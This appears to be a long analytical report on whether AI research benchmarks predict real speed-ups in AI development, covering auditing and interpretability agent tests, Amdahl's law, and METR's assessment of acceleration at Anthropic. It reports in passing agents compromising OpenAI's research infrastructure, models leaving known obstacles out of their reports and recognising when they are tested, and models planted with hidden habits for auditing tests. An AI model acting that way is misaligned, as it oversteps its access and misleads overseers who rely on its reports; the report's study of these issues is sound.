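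The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, is told that the model has a hidden habit. It questions the model and then makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if an LLM judge decides any of them is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. With that tool, a second language model writes many openings for a text and the model with the habit continues them, which can bring out material from its training.

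Success depended heavily on how the team had planted the habit. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group a model with an accidental fault would resemble. Tools for looking inside the model helped agents with some of the easier models but, on average, made them do worse with the more resistant ones. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text continuation, a useful tool, agents never used it.

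Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and it could write only 25,000 tokens per investigation, so stronger agents would probably do better. Every model in the test has a planted fault, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would report a fault in a sound model.

### Looking inside a model

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits the model's internal activity into separate signals called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find the feature that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 features in one of Google's small Gemma models. The agent writes its own sentences and sees which features respond.

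The score averages three parts. The first is how strongly the feature responds compared with one that experts chose. The second is how well the feature separates texts about the idea from similar texts, such as English sentences about Portugal. The third is whether the model changes its behaviour when the evaluators boost the feature, for example by answering in Portuguese.

The best of ten agents, which ran on Kimi K3, averaged 65.8 over 20 tasks, while the experts' features averaged 85.6. Agents came close to the experts at separating texts (92.9 against 98.9), but their best score for changing the model's behaviour was 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts. The two scores can differ because a feature can respond to Portuguese text without doing much to make the model write Portuguese.

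Some agents designed good experiments and then misread the results. Claude Opus 5 rejected a candidate feature for "cat" after finding that it also responded to "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". But on one attempt at the Portuguese task, it submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to its English sentence (4.50) than to its Portuguese one (3.81).

Other evaluators ask agents to replicate published interpretability findings. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) uses ten well-established results and gives the agent the hypothesis and a possible method. It also includes open questions nobody has studied. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that appeared competitive with earlier human analyses, but cautions against grading by agreement with published work. Explanations of a model's inner workings vary from run to run and often have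 no established right answer. An agent could also match a famous result because it had read about it, or disagree with one and be correct.

### Do machine learning scores forecast safety scores?

Five models took part in both Prime Intellect's August speedrun, where agents made the training of a small language model more efficient, and the interpretability test by Tan and colleagues:

| Model | Share of the speedrun gap closed | Interpretability score |
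|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.6% | 65.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.2% | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.4% | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 54.3 |

The five models rank in the same order on both tests, except that the top two swap places, and their interpretability scores are too close to tell apart. The rank correlation is 0.9. If the tests were unrelated, the rankings would match this well about 4% of the time. Tan and colleagues made a similar comparison with a general index of AI capability and found a correlation of 0.8, but they had only four models, and with so few, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance one time in six.

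Similar rankings on the two tests are not enough to support a forecast. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so two tests can rank models in the same order without measuring the same skill. The correlation with the speedrun also falls to 0.5 when the models are ranked only on the hardest part of the interpretability test, which is changing another model's behaviour.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge research ideas. It showed models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which was better. It kept only the judgements that experienced researchers felt strongly about after discussing their disagreements, and estimated that people agree with these judgements about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, which won the August speedrun by a wide margin, agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, its true rate could be anywhere from about 50%, the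 rate expected from guessing, to 69%. So a high score on a machine learning task may predict success at safety experiments but be little evidence that a model can tell which experiments are worth running.

### With and without a score

Wen and colleagues conclude that agents can already automate research whose results a program can grade. They argue that handing well-defined problems to agents would give researchers more time for vaguer ones that need human judgement, even if agents never learned to solve those. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that agents could run experiments to test and improve the methods people use to check other safety research.

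A more sceptical reading is that agents have succeeded only on the measurable part of this research. Kirgis and colleagues group the weak-to-strong study with other tests scored by a program, where agents can make much of their progress by trial and error. In their own shadow evaluations, experts judged two open-ended papers and rejected both. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

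*Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the strongest version of this case. It argues that where nobody can check the work well, it will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, and that agents will tend to make the same errors because they share training data and often the same model. Suppose each of five studies has a 10% chance of overlooking a certain danger. If the errors are independent, all five studies will overlook it in 1 case in 100,000. If all five agents have the same blind spot, all five studies will overlook it in 1 case in 10, so five studies that find no danger provide no more evidence than one.

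Some evidence suggests that agents think alike. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that independent reruns of automated alignment research arrive at the same strategies and failures. In the August study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy retrained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This lack of variety didn't seem to hurt results there, since runs that explored more widely did no better, but those agents could see from a score when an idea failed.

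The sceptical reading better describes what the tests cover, but the successes still matter because sycophancy and deception are real problems in models that people use. How much of safety research has a usable score is a separate question, and the answer could change as researchers build new tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect some failures to remain difficult even then, because these failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each fix had taken two days to test, the five agents in their study would have had time to try five fixes instead of about 150.

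## How far are the test tasks from work on frontier models?

The agents that reduced sycophancy and deception could train a small model and get a score in about half an hour. People who train a frontier model may wait weeks for a result, on thousands of processors that their colleagues also need. Some of these differences make tests overstate how useful an AI system would be at an AI company, and others make tests understate it.

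### Differences in both directions

| | Typical test | Work on a frontier model | As a guide to usefulness, the score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | One to eight | Thousands | Too high |
| Time until a result | Minutes or hours | Days or weeks | Too high |
| Goal | One stated number | Often unclear, and may change | Too high |
| Cost of a mistake | One wasted run | Can stop other people's work | Too high |
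| Code | A small program | A very large shared codebase | Too high or too low |
| Choice of task | The evaluator assigns every task | Researchers delegate what suits the agent | Too low |

The number of processors matters because agents rely on making many attempts. In RE-Bench, where each machine had one to six processors, Wijk and colleagues found that most agent solutions scored close to zero. But agents submitted new solutions over ten times faster than the human experts did, and a few were excellent. On one problem, two models each beat all nine experts.

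This strategy works only when failed attempts are cheap. At $2 per processor hour, a two-hour attempt on six processors costs $24, while a two-week run on 10,000 processors costs about $6.7 million. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, each success costs $384 on average in the first case and more than $100 million in the second. AI companies therefore try ideas on small models first, and someone has to decide which ones are worth a larger run.

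Mistakes can also spread through shared systems. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training jobs after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with many new restrictions, and reinforcement learning work fell sharply while teams adapted. An agent in a sealed test environment can ruin only its own run, so its score doesn't reflect this kind of damage.

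Real goals are often what Toner and colleagues call "messy", meaning that the instructions are imprecise, the work depends on a lot of background or on other people, and success is hard to measure. Few tests include such tasks because clean ones are easier to specify and score repeatedly.

Large codebases may be less of an obstacle than they seem. According to an Anthropic publication quoted by Toner and colleagues, new data scientists at the company give Claude Code the whole codebase to help them learn it, and security engineers solve some problems three times as fast as when they scanned the code by hand. OpenAI reports fewer questions in one of its main internal help channels, and one of its teams has stopped holding help sessions for researchers. Both companies sell these tools, and neither reports what share of the answers were wrong.

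Researchers also choose what to delegate. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 test tasks. If a researcher can pick out 30 tasks on which it succeeds 90% of the time, she can delegate those, get about 27 done, and do the rest herself. The agent is then much more useful to her than you would expect from its 40% score. She can also step in when it gets stuck, as people did in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI analysed.

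### A method that wins on a small scale can lose on a large one

Trying ideas on small models saves money, but the idea that works best on them may not be the best on large models. In 2020, a Google team led by Alexey Dosovitskiy compared two kinds of image classifier. The established kind, a convolutional network, has built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. The new kind, the Vision Transformer, cuts a picture into patches and has to learn most of this from examples.

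"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared a Transformer with a convolutional network, which has assumptions about images built into its design. The Transformer did much worse when both were trained on 9 million pictures, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. The built-in assumptions help when examples are scarce, but with enough examples a model can learn more useful patterns than the ones its designers chose. A researcher who could run only the smaller experiment would have had good reason to drop the method that works better with more data.

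The reversal happens when one method starts out worse but improves faster. Suppose each method's error rate follows

error = *a* × *N*^(−*b*),

where *N* is the number of training pictures in millions, *a* is the error at one million, and *b* sets how quickly the error falls. Method A has *a* = 30% and *b* = 0.1, and method B has *a* = 45% and *b* = 0.2:

| Training pictures | Error of method A | Error of method B |
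|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30.0% | 45.0% |
| 10 million | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| 100 million | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 300 million | 17.0% | 14.4% |

The curves cross where *N* = (45/30)^(1/(0.2 − 0.1)) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 million pictures. You can't see this from the first row alone, but you can suspect it from the first two, because ten times as much data cuts A's error by 21% and B's by 37%. The Scaling Law Experiment in RE-Bench tests this kind of reasoning, but most tests of method improvement score a program at one size. An agent that chose method B would lose marks even though B is better at full scale.

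Results from small models sometimes carry over, as with the speedrun techniques that developers later used in frontier models. But one of the training methods that Wen and colleagues' agents found on small models brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. One case isn't enough to tell how often gains on small models disappear at larger scale, and evaluators rarely run the larger follow-up experiment.

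### What METR and the Georgetown workshop concluded

Wijk and colleagues at METR acknowledge that RE-Bench may overstate what agents can do, because its problems are smaller in scope than real research engineering and have clearer objectives and quicker feedback. They add that it may also understate what agents can do, because model output costs very little compared with expert labour, which leaves room to spend much more on getting a better result.

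The test was designed mainly to rule out the possibility that agents can automate experts' work. If agents do much worse than experts under equal conditions, they probably can't automate that work, but success on small, clear problems isn't good evidence that they can. Since then, agents have almost certainly overtaken experts working for eight hours, so a current model's score can no longer rule out automation.

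In January 2026, Toner and colleagues judged the existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for measuring how far AI research has been automated or forecasting how that automation will progress. They divide the work into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They knew of several benchmarks for the first level, a few for the second and none for the top two.

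The gap has narrowed a little. Their example of a test for ideas is to have an AI system find ways to improve another model's training loss, and Prime Intellect's August speedrun comes close to this. Their test for the top rung would have an AI system carry out a whole research campaign. The study by Kirgis and colleagues partly does this, but people supplied its two questions.

A realistic test of work on frontier models would need a company's training code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep these private, and a public copy could end up in the training data of later models. Toner and colleagues still want better benchmarks, because a capability shows up in tests before people adopt it at work.

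### Tests that companies build from their own work

AI companies already have material for realistic tests in their own code. OpenAI's 2025 system cards include a test based on changes its employees had made to its code. The agent received the code from before a change and a description of what to do, and hidden unit tests checked its work. OpenAI's o1 model scored 12%, o3 scored 44% and GPT-5 scored 45%. The code was real, but someone had already decided which change to make and how to check it.

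By September 2026, this test was not among the five that OpenAI used to assess GPT-6 Astra's research ability. OpenAI had also replaced the faulty OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the July announcement of that family of models, gives scores on four of the newer tests and on a combined index of progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve AI systems. Sol is the largest of the three models and Luna the smallest:

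| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging OpenAI's research | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Writing fast low-level programs | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| Training a small language model (NanoGPT) | 9.7% | 14.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Post-training small models (PostTrainBench Lite) | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
| Combined index | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% |

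Sol's 16-point lead over GPT-5.5 on the index doesn't come from one task, since Sol scored higher on all four, by 7 to 32 points. But the cheaper Terra beat Sol on two of them. The index can't be a simple average of the four scores, because Luna is behind GPT-5.5 on three of them but slightly ahead on the index. It must include other tests or use unequal weights, which the announcement doesn't explain.

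The debugging test may soon be unable to measure further improvement. If the July version had the same 41 bugs as the version in the Astra card, Sol fixed 28 and Astra fixed 32, leaving nine that Astra didn't fix. Some of those nine may be faulty problems, as some were in the test this one replaced.

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability, so the tests could no longer help rule out a dangerous level of that ability. On one test, the model made a small program 427 times faster, well above the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. A survey can cover messy work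 that a program can't score, but these employees were judging their own company's product.

In September, OpenAI's assessment was that GPT-6 Astra fell short of "High" capability in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a separate section of tests for that level. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets it, and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not.

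This is the company's own judgement, and outsiders can't rerun tests built from its private work. In the same month, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees. The two findings are compatible, because Epoch AI used tasks from its own work, which differs from engineering at OpenAI.

The card also reports two changes in behaviour that could make tests less representative of real work. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A hidden unit test would catch unfinished work even if the report didn't mention it, but a researcher who has delegated a week of work depends on the report. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its behaviour in a test may be a poorer guide to its behaviour at work.

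### GPT-5.6 Sol and the training of Luna

The most striking claim about real frontier work came in a presentation at the launch of GPT-5.6, when OpenAI said that Sol had post-trained the smaller Luna model on its own. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a short, loosely specified prompt in Codex, telling it to find the right training settings, choose suitable processors, start the training program and check that everything was running. OpenAI showed the prompt with parts blacked out. One of its researchers said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this job.

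Two days after the launch, OpenAI employee Jason Liu said that most of the settings already existed because OpenAI had used them to post-train Sol. Sol had to adapt them to the smaller model and run the job. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers "maybe an extra two weeks". That is about 160 hours if both worked on nothing else, but nobody timed people doing the same job.

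In PostTrainBench, an agent has to devise its own training method. For Luna, OpenAI's researchers had already worked out most of the method, so Sol's task required less invention, but it was on a much larger scale and a failure would have cost far more. A company that already has a good method can use an agent that would struggle to devise one, so benchmarks may understate such an agent's value.

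The public evidence supports only a modest version of the claim. Neither the section of OpenAI's announcement on how GPT-5.6 speeds up its research nor the model's system card mentions Luna's training, as Kirgis and colleagues noted. OpenAI hasn't said publicly how often people stepped in, whether earlier attempts failed, or how Luna compared with a version that people had post-trained. One success can't show how reliably an agent does this kind of work, and in November OpenAI still described its coding agents' performance in AI research as uneven.

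## Do benchmark scores predict faster AI research?

A high benchmark score speeds up research only if several other things happen afterwards. Suppose a new agent scores twice as high as the old one on a test of improving image classifiers. The researcher gets a better classifier sooner only if each of these steps works:

1. She gives the agent real work, and it succeeds there about as often as it did in the test.
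2. The agent saves her more time than she spends instructing it and checking its results. The gain is called uplift.
3. She uses the saved time to run more experiments, or better ones, and has the processors to run them.
4. Those experiments teach her something that improves the classifier.

Benchmark scores can keep rising without making research faster. A researcher may not trust the agent with the work that fills most of her day, or she may spend the hours it saves looking for its mistakes. Her processors may already be too busy to run more experiments, or the extra experiments may be small variations that teach her nothing.

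### Amdahl's law

Even a very large uplift on one part of the work has a limited effect on the whole. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the effect. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose the researcher spends 60 hours of a 100-hour project writing code and setting up experiments, and an agent makes that part five times faster. The 60 hours shrink to 12 and the other 40 stay the same, so the project takes 52 hours and is about 1.9 times faster. Other cases work out like this:

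| Speed-up of the part that AI helps with | AI helps with 60% of the work | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 5 times | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 50 times | 2.4 | 4.6 | 14.5 |
| The part takes no time at all | 2.5 | 5 | 20 |

Speeding up 60% of research work 50-fold saves less time than speeding up 80% of it 5-fold. Most benchmarks measure how well an agent does one kind of work, so a score can rise steeply while research as a whole speeds up only a little. On Anthropic's training-code task, for example, Claude went from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up in eleven months. How much that rise speeds up research depends mainly on how much of a researcher's week resembles the task.

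In the 100-hour project, the share of hours spent without AI help grew from 40% to 77%. OpenAI expects the same for its own researchers, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of their effort and becoming the bottleneck.

The formula assumes that the researcher does the same mix of work as before. If experiments take much less work, she might run ten instead of two and rely less on choosing well, so her gain could be larger than the formula gives. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But the company would probably never have assigned an engineer to those errors for four years, so counting the fixes as four years saved would overstate the gain.

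### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI published reports in September and November 2026 on how its own researchers use agents. These are better evidence of use than a benchmark because they cover tasks the researchers needed done. For the September report, an AI classifier used the researchers' sessions to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. If researchers often abandon failed attempts without saying so, that rule makes the success rates too high.

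According to the November report, agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary greatly by type of work. Three of the figures below come from OpenAI. Those for technical questions and environments come from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

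| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. This effect could be large. For example, if researchers delegated only monitoring runs and writing serving code, and the success rate on each stayed at its value in the table, then increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of the tasks would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. A similar shift may have happened, since the September report describes notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring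 and technical help, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. But it also describes researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. There are no published estimates of the size of either effect.

Researchers' use of agents has grown faster than the agents' success. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from $7,000 in August to $23,000 in October. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to iXBT, and over 10% were running at least 16. These figures measure what goes into research, so they don't show whether someone running 16 agents is getting 16 people's work done or throwing most of it away.

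To estimate the agents' value, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep them for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, each person gets 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7 times, as much done with agents. The answer about computing power gives 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4 times. Both figures are probably too high, because a team that loses some of its people keeps its computing power, and vice versa, so its output falls by a smaller proportion than the resource it loses. The questions were also hypothetical.

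The ideas still come mostly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a news article, describes what researchers told OpenAI about its two latest flagship models. The pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, but described working out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who work on post-training and safety monitoring said people had supplied all their ideas for both models. These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to assign credit for an idea that came out of a long conversation. They are consistent with the September finding that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents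 produced.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic publishes a single figure for how much of its AI research Claude does. It rates the work on a scale from AL0 to AL5 and says Claude "leads" work when it can do most of it from a general request while a person supervises. This definition is nearly the same as level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Infobae notes that none of the work Anthropic measured was done without human involvement.

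Claude models did the rating, so the index could rise because a newer model gives higher scores to the same work or because the work is closer to the rater's own style. Having people check a sample of the ratings would show how large this problem is.

Even an accurate figure of 26% is a poor measure of how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and did not speed up the rest, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1 / 0.74, or 1.35 times. To nearly double the overall speed, Claude would also have to make the other 74% about 1.4 times faster by assisting with it rather than leading it. The index leaves out that assistance, which may currently matter more than the work Claude leads.

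Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates Anthropic's figures and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. His projection is based on half a year of data and assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads. The uneven success rates at OpenAI are evidence against that assumption.

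### Uplift that somebody timed

Anthropic also asks its staff how much faster they work. In March 2026, the median estimate from 130 employees on its research teams was that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, the average in informal Slack polls was around 12 times for the strongest internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

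People can be wrong about this, and even about whether AI is helping them at all. The best evidence is a randomized trial METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced developers, each of whom had contributed for years to a large open-source project. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, a Japanese-language article on the trial, every developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bug fixes and new features, and METR decided at random whether AI tools were allowed on each one. Most developers chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected the tools to make them 24% faster. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had made them 20% faster.

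Benchmarks from about the same time did not point to this result. On RE-Bench, the best agents had already scored four times as high as experts in the first two hours. One reason for the difference is that the developers in the trial, unlike RE-Bench's experts, knew their code very well and had less to gain from help. Another is that a benchmark that uses only automatic tests can count code as a success when a developer would still have to fix it. In METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), an agent's code for a small set of the trial's tasks often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review.

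METR calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and current agents are far stronger, so the 19% slowdown can't be used to estimate the effect of AI tools now. The gap between how fast developers felt they worked and how fast they actually worked is more likely to have lasted. Recruiting developers to repeat the trial today would also be hard if others value their agents as much as OpenAI's staff do, and those who agreed to do half their tasks without AI might be the people it helps least.

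More code isn't proof of faster research either. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Outside AI companies, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity much more than they raised the number of software releases.

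### More experiments

Coding faster helps research only if it leads to more or better experiments. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, but OpenAI's supply of processors also grew a great deal, and either could have caused the rise.

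An episode in August suggests how tight the supply of processors is. OpenAI put new security restrictions on work with Astra, and in the following week the processors assigned to reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed processors. If researchers fill spare processors within days, most of them already have more experiments than they can run. In that case, an agent that writes experiments faster adds to the queue, and it speeds up research only if it makes the experiments need less compute or helps people pick better ones.

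Anthropic argues that AI would speed up progress even if it never learned to choose good problems, because each researcher could direct far more work. That argument is strongest when researchers' time is the limit, because when processors are the limit, directing more work means dividing the same processors among more experiments.

### Has progress itself become faster?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company reported finding no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. According to thezvi, the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

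METR then examined data inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, and past measurements of how efficiently the company trains its models. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

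The main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. METR compared how many points a year Anthropic's models gained before and after October 2025. The answer depends on which models and methods go into the comparison:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
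| METR, with Anthropic's unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The last two rows come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's main estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Outsiders who followed only public releases had less reason to infer an acceleration. The 1.4 is harder to interpret. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the unsigned blog Bot Mutiny, reports that METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

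OpenAI's own figures suggest a smaller change. Its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of the same index since August 2025, according to iXBT. That is 1.2 times Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict, because the periods and the versions of the index differ, and Anthropic may have started from a slower pace.

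METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, with other causes playing a large part in late 2025. If so, AI is responsible for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, out of a total of 1.9. Applying the same 80% to the total's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives roughly 1.4 to 2.4, so AI's contribution could be below or above a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks Anthropic has probably crossed its threshold, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy. Whether it has been crossed depends partly on whether the policy counts all acceleration or only the part that AI causes.

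The staff polls are consistent with a doubling only after accounting for Amdahl's law, because the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and didn't speed up the other half, the whole would be about 1.85 times faster. METR still treats the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not translate directly into a gain for the company.

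Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR did use its access to correct Anthropic on one point, saying that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press story in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

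### What the acceleration implies

According to thezvi, the assessment means that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck in between. METR looked for limits in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence that any would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident of this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

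METR itself warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025, the basis of the comparison, may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a study of public benchmarks, finds a clear acceleration since 2024 but adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration in progress. According to McCandlish's summary of its findings, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

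METR's evidence favours the view that AI is already greatly speeding up work at one company, since no rival explanation accounts for the change as well and the outside reviewers saw more than they could publish. But it only weakly supports the idea that a runaway process is imminent. The speedup so far comes mainly from people working faster with AI assistance, and Amdahl's law limits how far that can go while people still make the central choices. A runaway process would require those choices to become faster too, and the evidence on them (the rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study and the recollections at OpenAI) is thin and mostly suggests that people still make them.

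Using the assessment to defend benchmarks is also circular, because the assessment itself relies on an index of benchmarks. It shows that benchmark scores are rising faster, but not that high scores on research benchmarks were followed by faster research.

### What a real test would need

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a real outcome. To measure it, an evaluator would need research scores for a series of models, recorded before the models went into use, and a later measure of research speed that doesn't come from the same kind of test. One possible measure is the amount of computing power a company needs to train a model to a given quality, which falls as researchers find better methods. METR saw data of this sort at Anthropic, so a company could measure predictive validity privately now.

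A simple correlation between benchmark scores and research speed would not be enough to show that the scores predict faster research. Between 2024 and 2026, scores on research benchmarks, spending, processors and headcount all rose at AI companies, so any one of them will appear to predict faster progress. A better test is whether the models with the biggest jumps in score also brought the biggest jumps in research speed, after allowing for computing power and staff. With perhaps five or six major models a year at each company, chance could easily produce or hide such a pattern.

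A randomized trial would avoid most of these problems. A company could randomly give half of its teams the new model and leave the other half with the old one for three months, with equal processors, and have judges rate the results without knowing which model each team used. If the benchmark predicts uplift, the difference in results should be larger for pairs of models whose scores differ more. However, the trial would need many teams. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference Δ requires about 16 × (σ/Δ)² teams in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of output across teams. If σ is 40% of average output and the new model adds 20%, the trial needs 16 × 2² = 64 teams in each group, or 128 in all.

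Switching the same teams back and forth between models would require far fewer teams than a comparison of separate groups, because each team would serve as its own comparison. However, what teams learned with the stronger model would carry over into the weeks without it. A company that delayed a new model for half of its teams would also lose weeks of faster work, and it would have to repeat the delay for each new model to learn whether bigger jumps in score bring bigger gains.

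Past forecasts offer a rougher check, and the result is unfavorable to the benchmarks. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Few people know the research benchmarks better, so either the scores held too little information to forecast the doubling that METR estimates, or that estimate is too high.
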